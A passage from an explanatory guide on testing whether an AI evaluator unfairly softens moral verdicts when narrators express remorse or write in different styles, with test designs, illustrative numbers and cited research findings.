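| New fact | "My friend rang twice and I ignored it." | "My friend rang twice and I ignored it. I feel awful about it." |

The evaluator's rating of how wrong the act was may differ between the two rows, because ignoring the calls made things worse. The rating should not differ between the two columns, though the tone and advice may differ as much as the developer likes.

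The test should ask about each of the five judgments separately: wrongness, blameworthiness, character, risk of repetition and the right response. A single score would hide a legitimate change in one judgment and an error in another. The facts, the order of events, the question and the settings should be the same in every version. The evaluator should see each version in a separate conversation, unlike the models in Saim and Jiang's experiment.

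The developer could test a few more versions to rule out other explanations. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "It was a Thursday", would show how much an irrelevant addition changes the verdict. Adding "I've been feeling low lately" would show whether any mention of emotion has the same effect as remorse. The developer could also add "I've stuck to the facts here and left out how I feel." If the evaluator judges that version more leniently than the plain story, it may be penalizing narrators who leave out their feelings without explaining why.

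Some shifts are legitimate and others are errors:

| Addition to the story | Legitimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Remorse, when the facts are clear | Gentler wording, more help with making amends | The act becomes less wrong |
| Remorse, when the facts are vague | A question, or a verdict for each possibility | A confident verdict based on the remorse |
| Remorse with a new admission | More blame for what the narrator admitted | Less blame because the admission sounded honest |
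| Remorse with later repair | Less reproach, a more hopeful forecast | The original act becomes less wrong |
| Self-blame from a blameless narrator | Reassurance | The evaluator agrees that she was at fault |
| "I'd do it again" | A worse forecast, a question about why | The original act becomes more wrong |

Models don't always give the same verdict twice, so the developer has to repeat each test. On a sample of 200 posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 answers per post. Small edits changed a model's verdict most often on posts where its repeated answers disagreed. Using a statistical model, they estimated that edits would change 15% to 25% of verdicts on posts where a model was consistent, and 35% to 55% where it was much less consistent. A good test therefore needs both clear and doubtful stories. It should give separate results for each, because a change of verdict is most worrying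 when the story is clear.

The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose that out of 1,000 verdicts, the neutral sentence changes 80, with 40 moving towards leniency and 40 towards blame. The remorseful sentence changes 100, with 85 moving towards leniency and 15 towards blame. The remorseful sentence changes only 20 more verdicts than the neutral one, but it produces a net shift of 70 towards leniency, while the neutral sentence produces none.

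People should check the altered stories too, particularly if a model wrote them. Of the altered posts that reviewers checked for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 94% passed on all five yes-or-no questions. The failures were minor, such as a change of tone or an awkwardly placed sentence, but a change of tone could spoil a test of remorse. The researchers also didn't let Gemini judge the altered posts, because it had written them and might favour its own writing. The developer should run the test in ordinary conversation as well as with fixed labels, since models can be far more lenient without the labels.

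### Whether the evaluator is fair to people who write less well

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that models may treat people unequally if verdicts depend on how skilfully people present their stories. Courts have a similar concern. The Sentencing Council revised its explanation of remorse among changes intended to address equality and diversity in sentencing.

To check whether writing style affects how much credit an evaluator gives for remorse, a developer could write the same story in several styles, such as polished prose, plain prose, misspelled prose, a regional dialect and the English of someone still learning it. Each style needs one version with remorse and one without, so that the developer can compare how much the remorse changes the blame score. Suppose it lowers the average score by 0.6 points in polished prose and by 0.2 in misspelled prose. The evaluator is wrong to lower the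 score for remorse alone in either style, and it is also giving three times as much credit to people who spell well.

Average verdicts could hide this, because an evaluator might give both styles the same average score by being slightly harsher towards polished writers who express no remorse. The developer should measure the effect of remorse within each style and compare the advice too, since a badly spelled confession might get the right verdict but a shorter, less helpful reply.

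Stories from people who really write in these ways would be better. A model that imitates a poor speller may produce a caricature or drop a fact. The original writers could check that any edited versions still mean the same thing.

Even an evaluator that ignores spelling may judge some people unfairly, because less confident writers may leave out facts that would help them. Someone who writes only "didnt get my mate from hospital, feel bad" might have spent the night looking after a sick child. The developer should test whether the evaluator asks that narrator what happened, and whether it then reaches the same verdict as it would for a better writer who gave those facts at the start.
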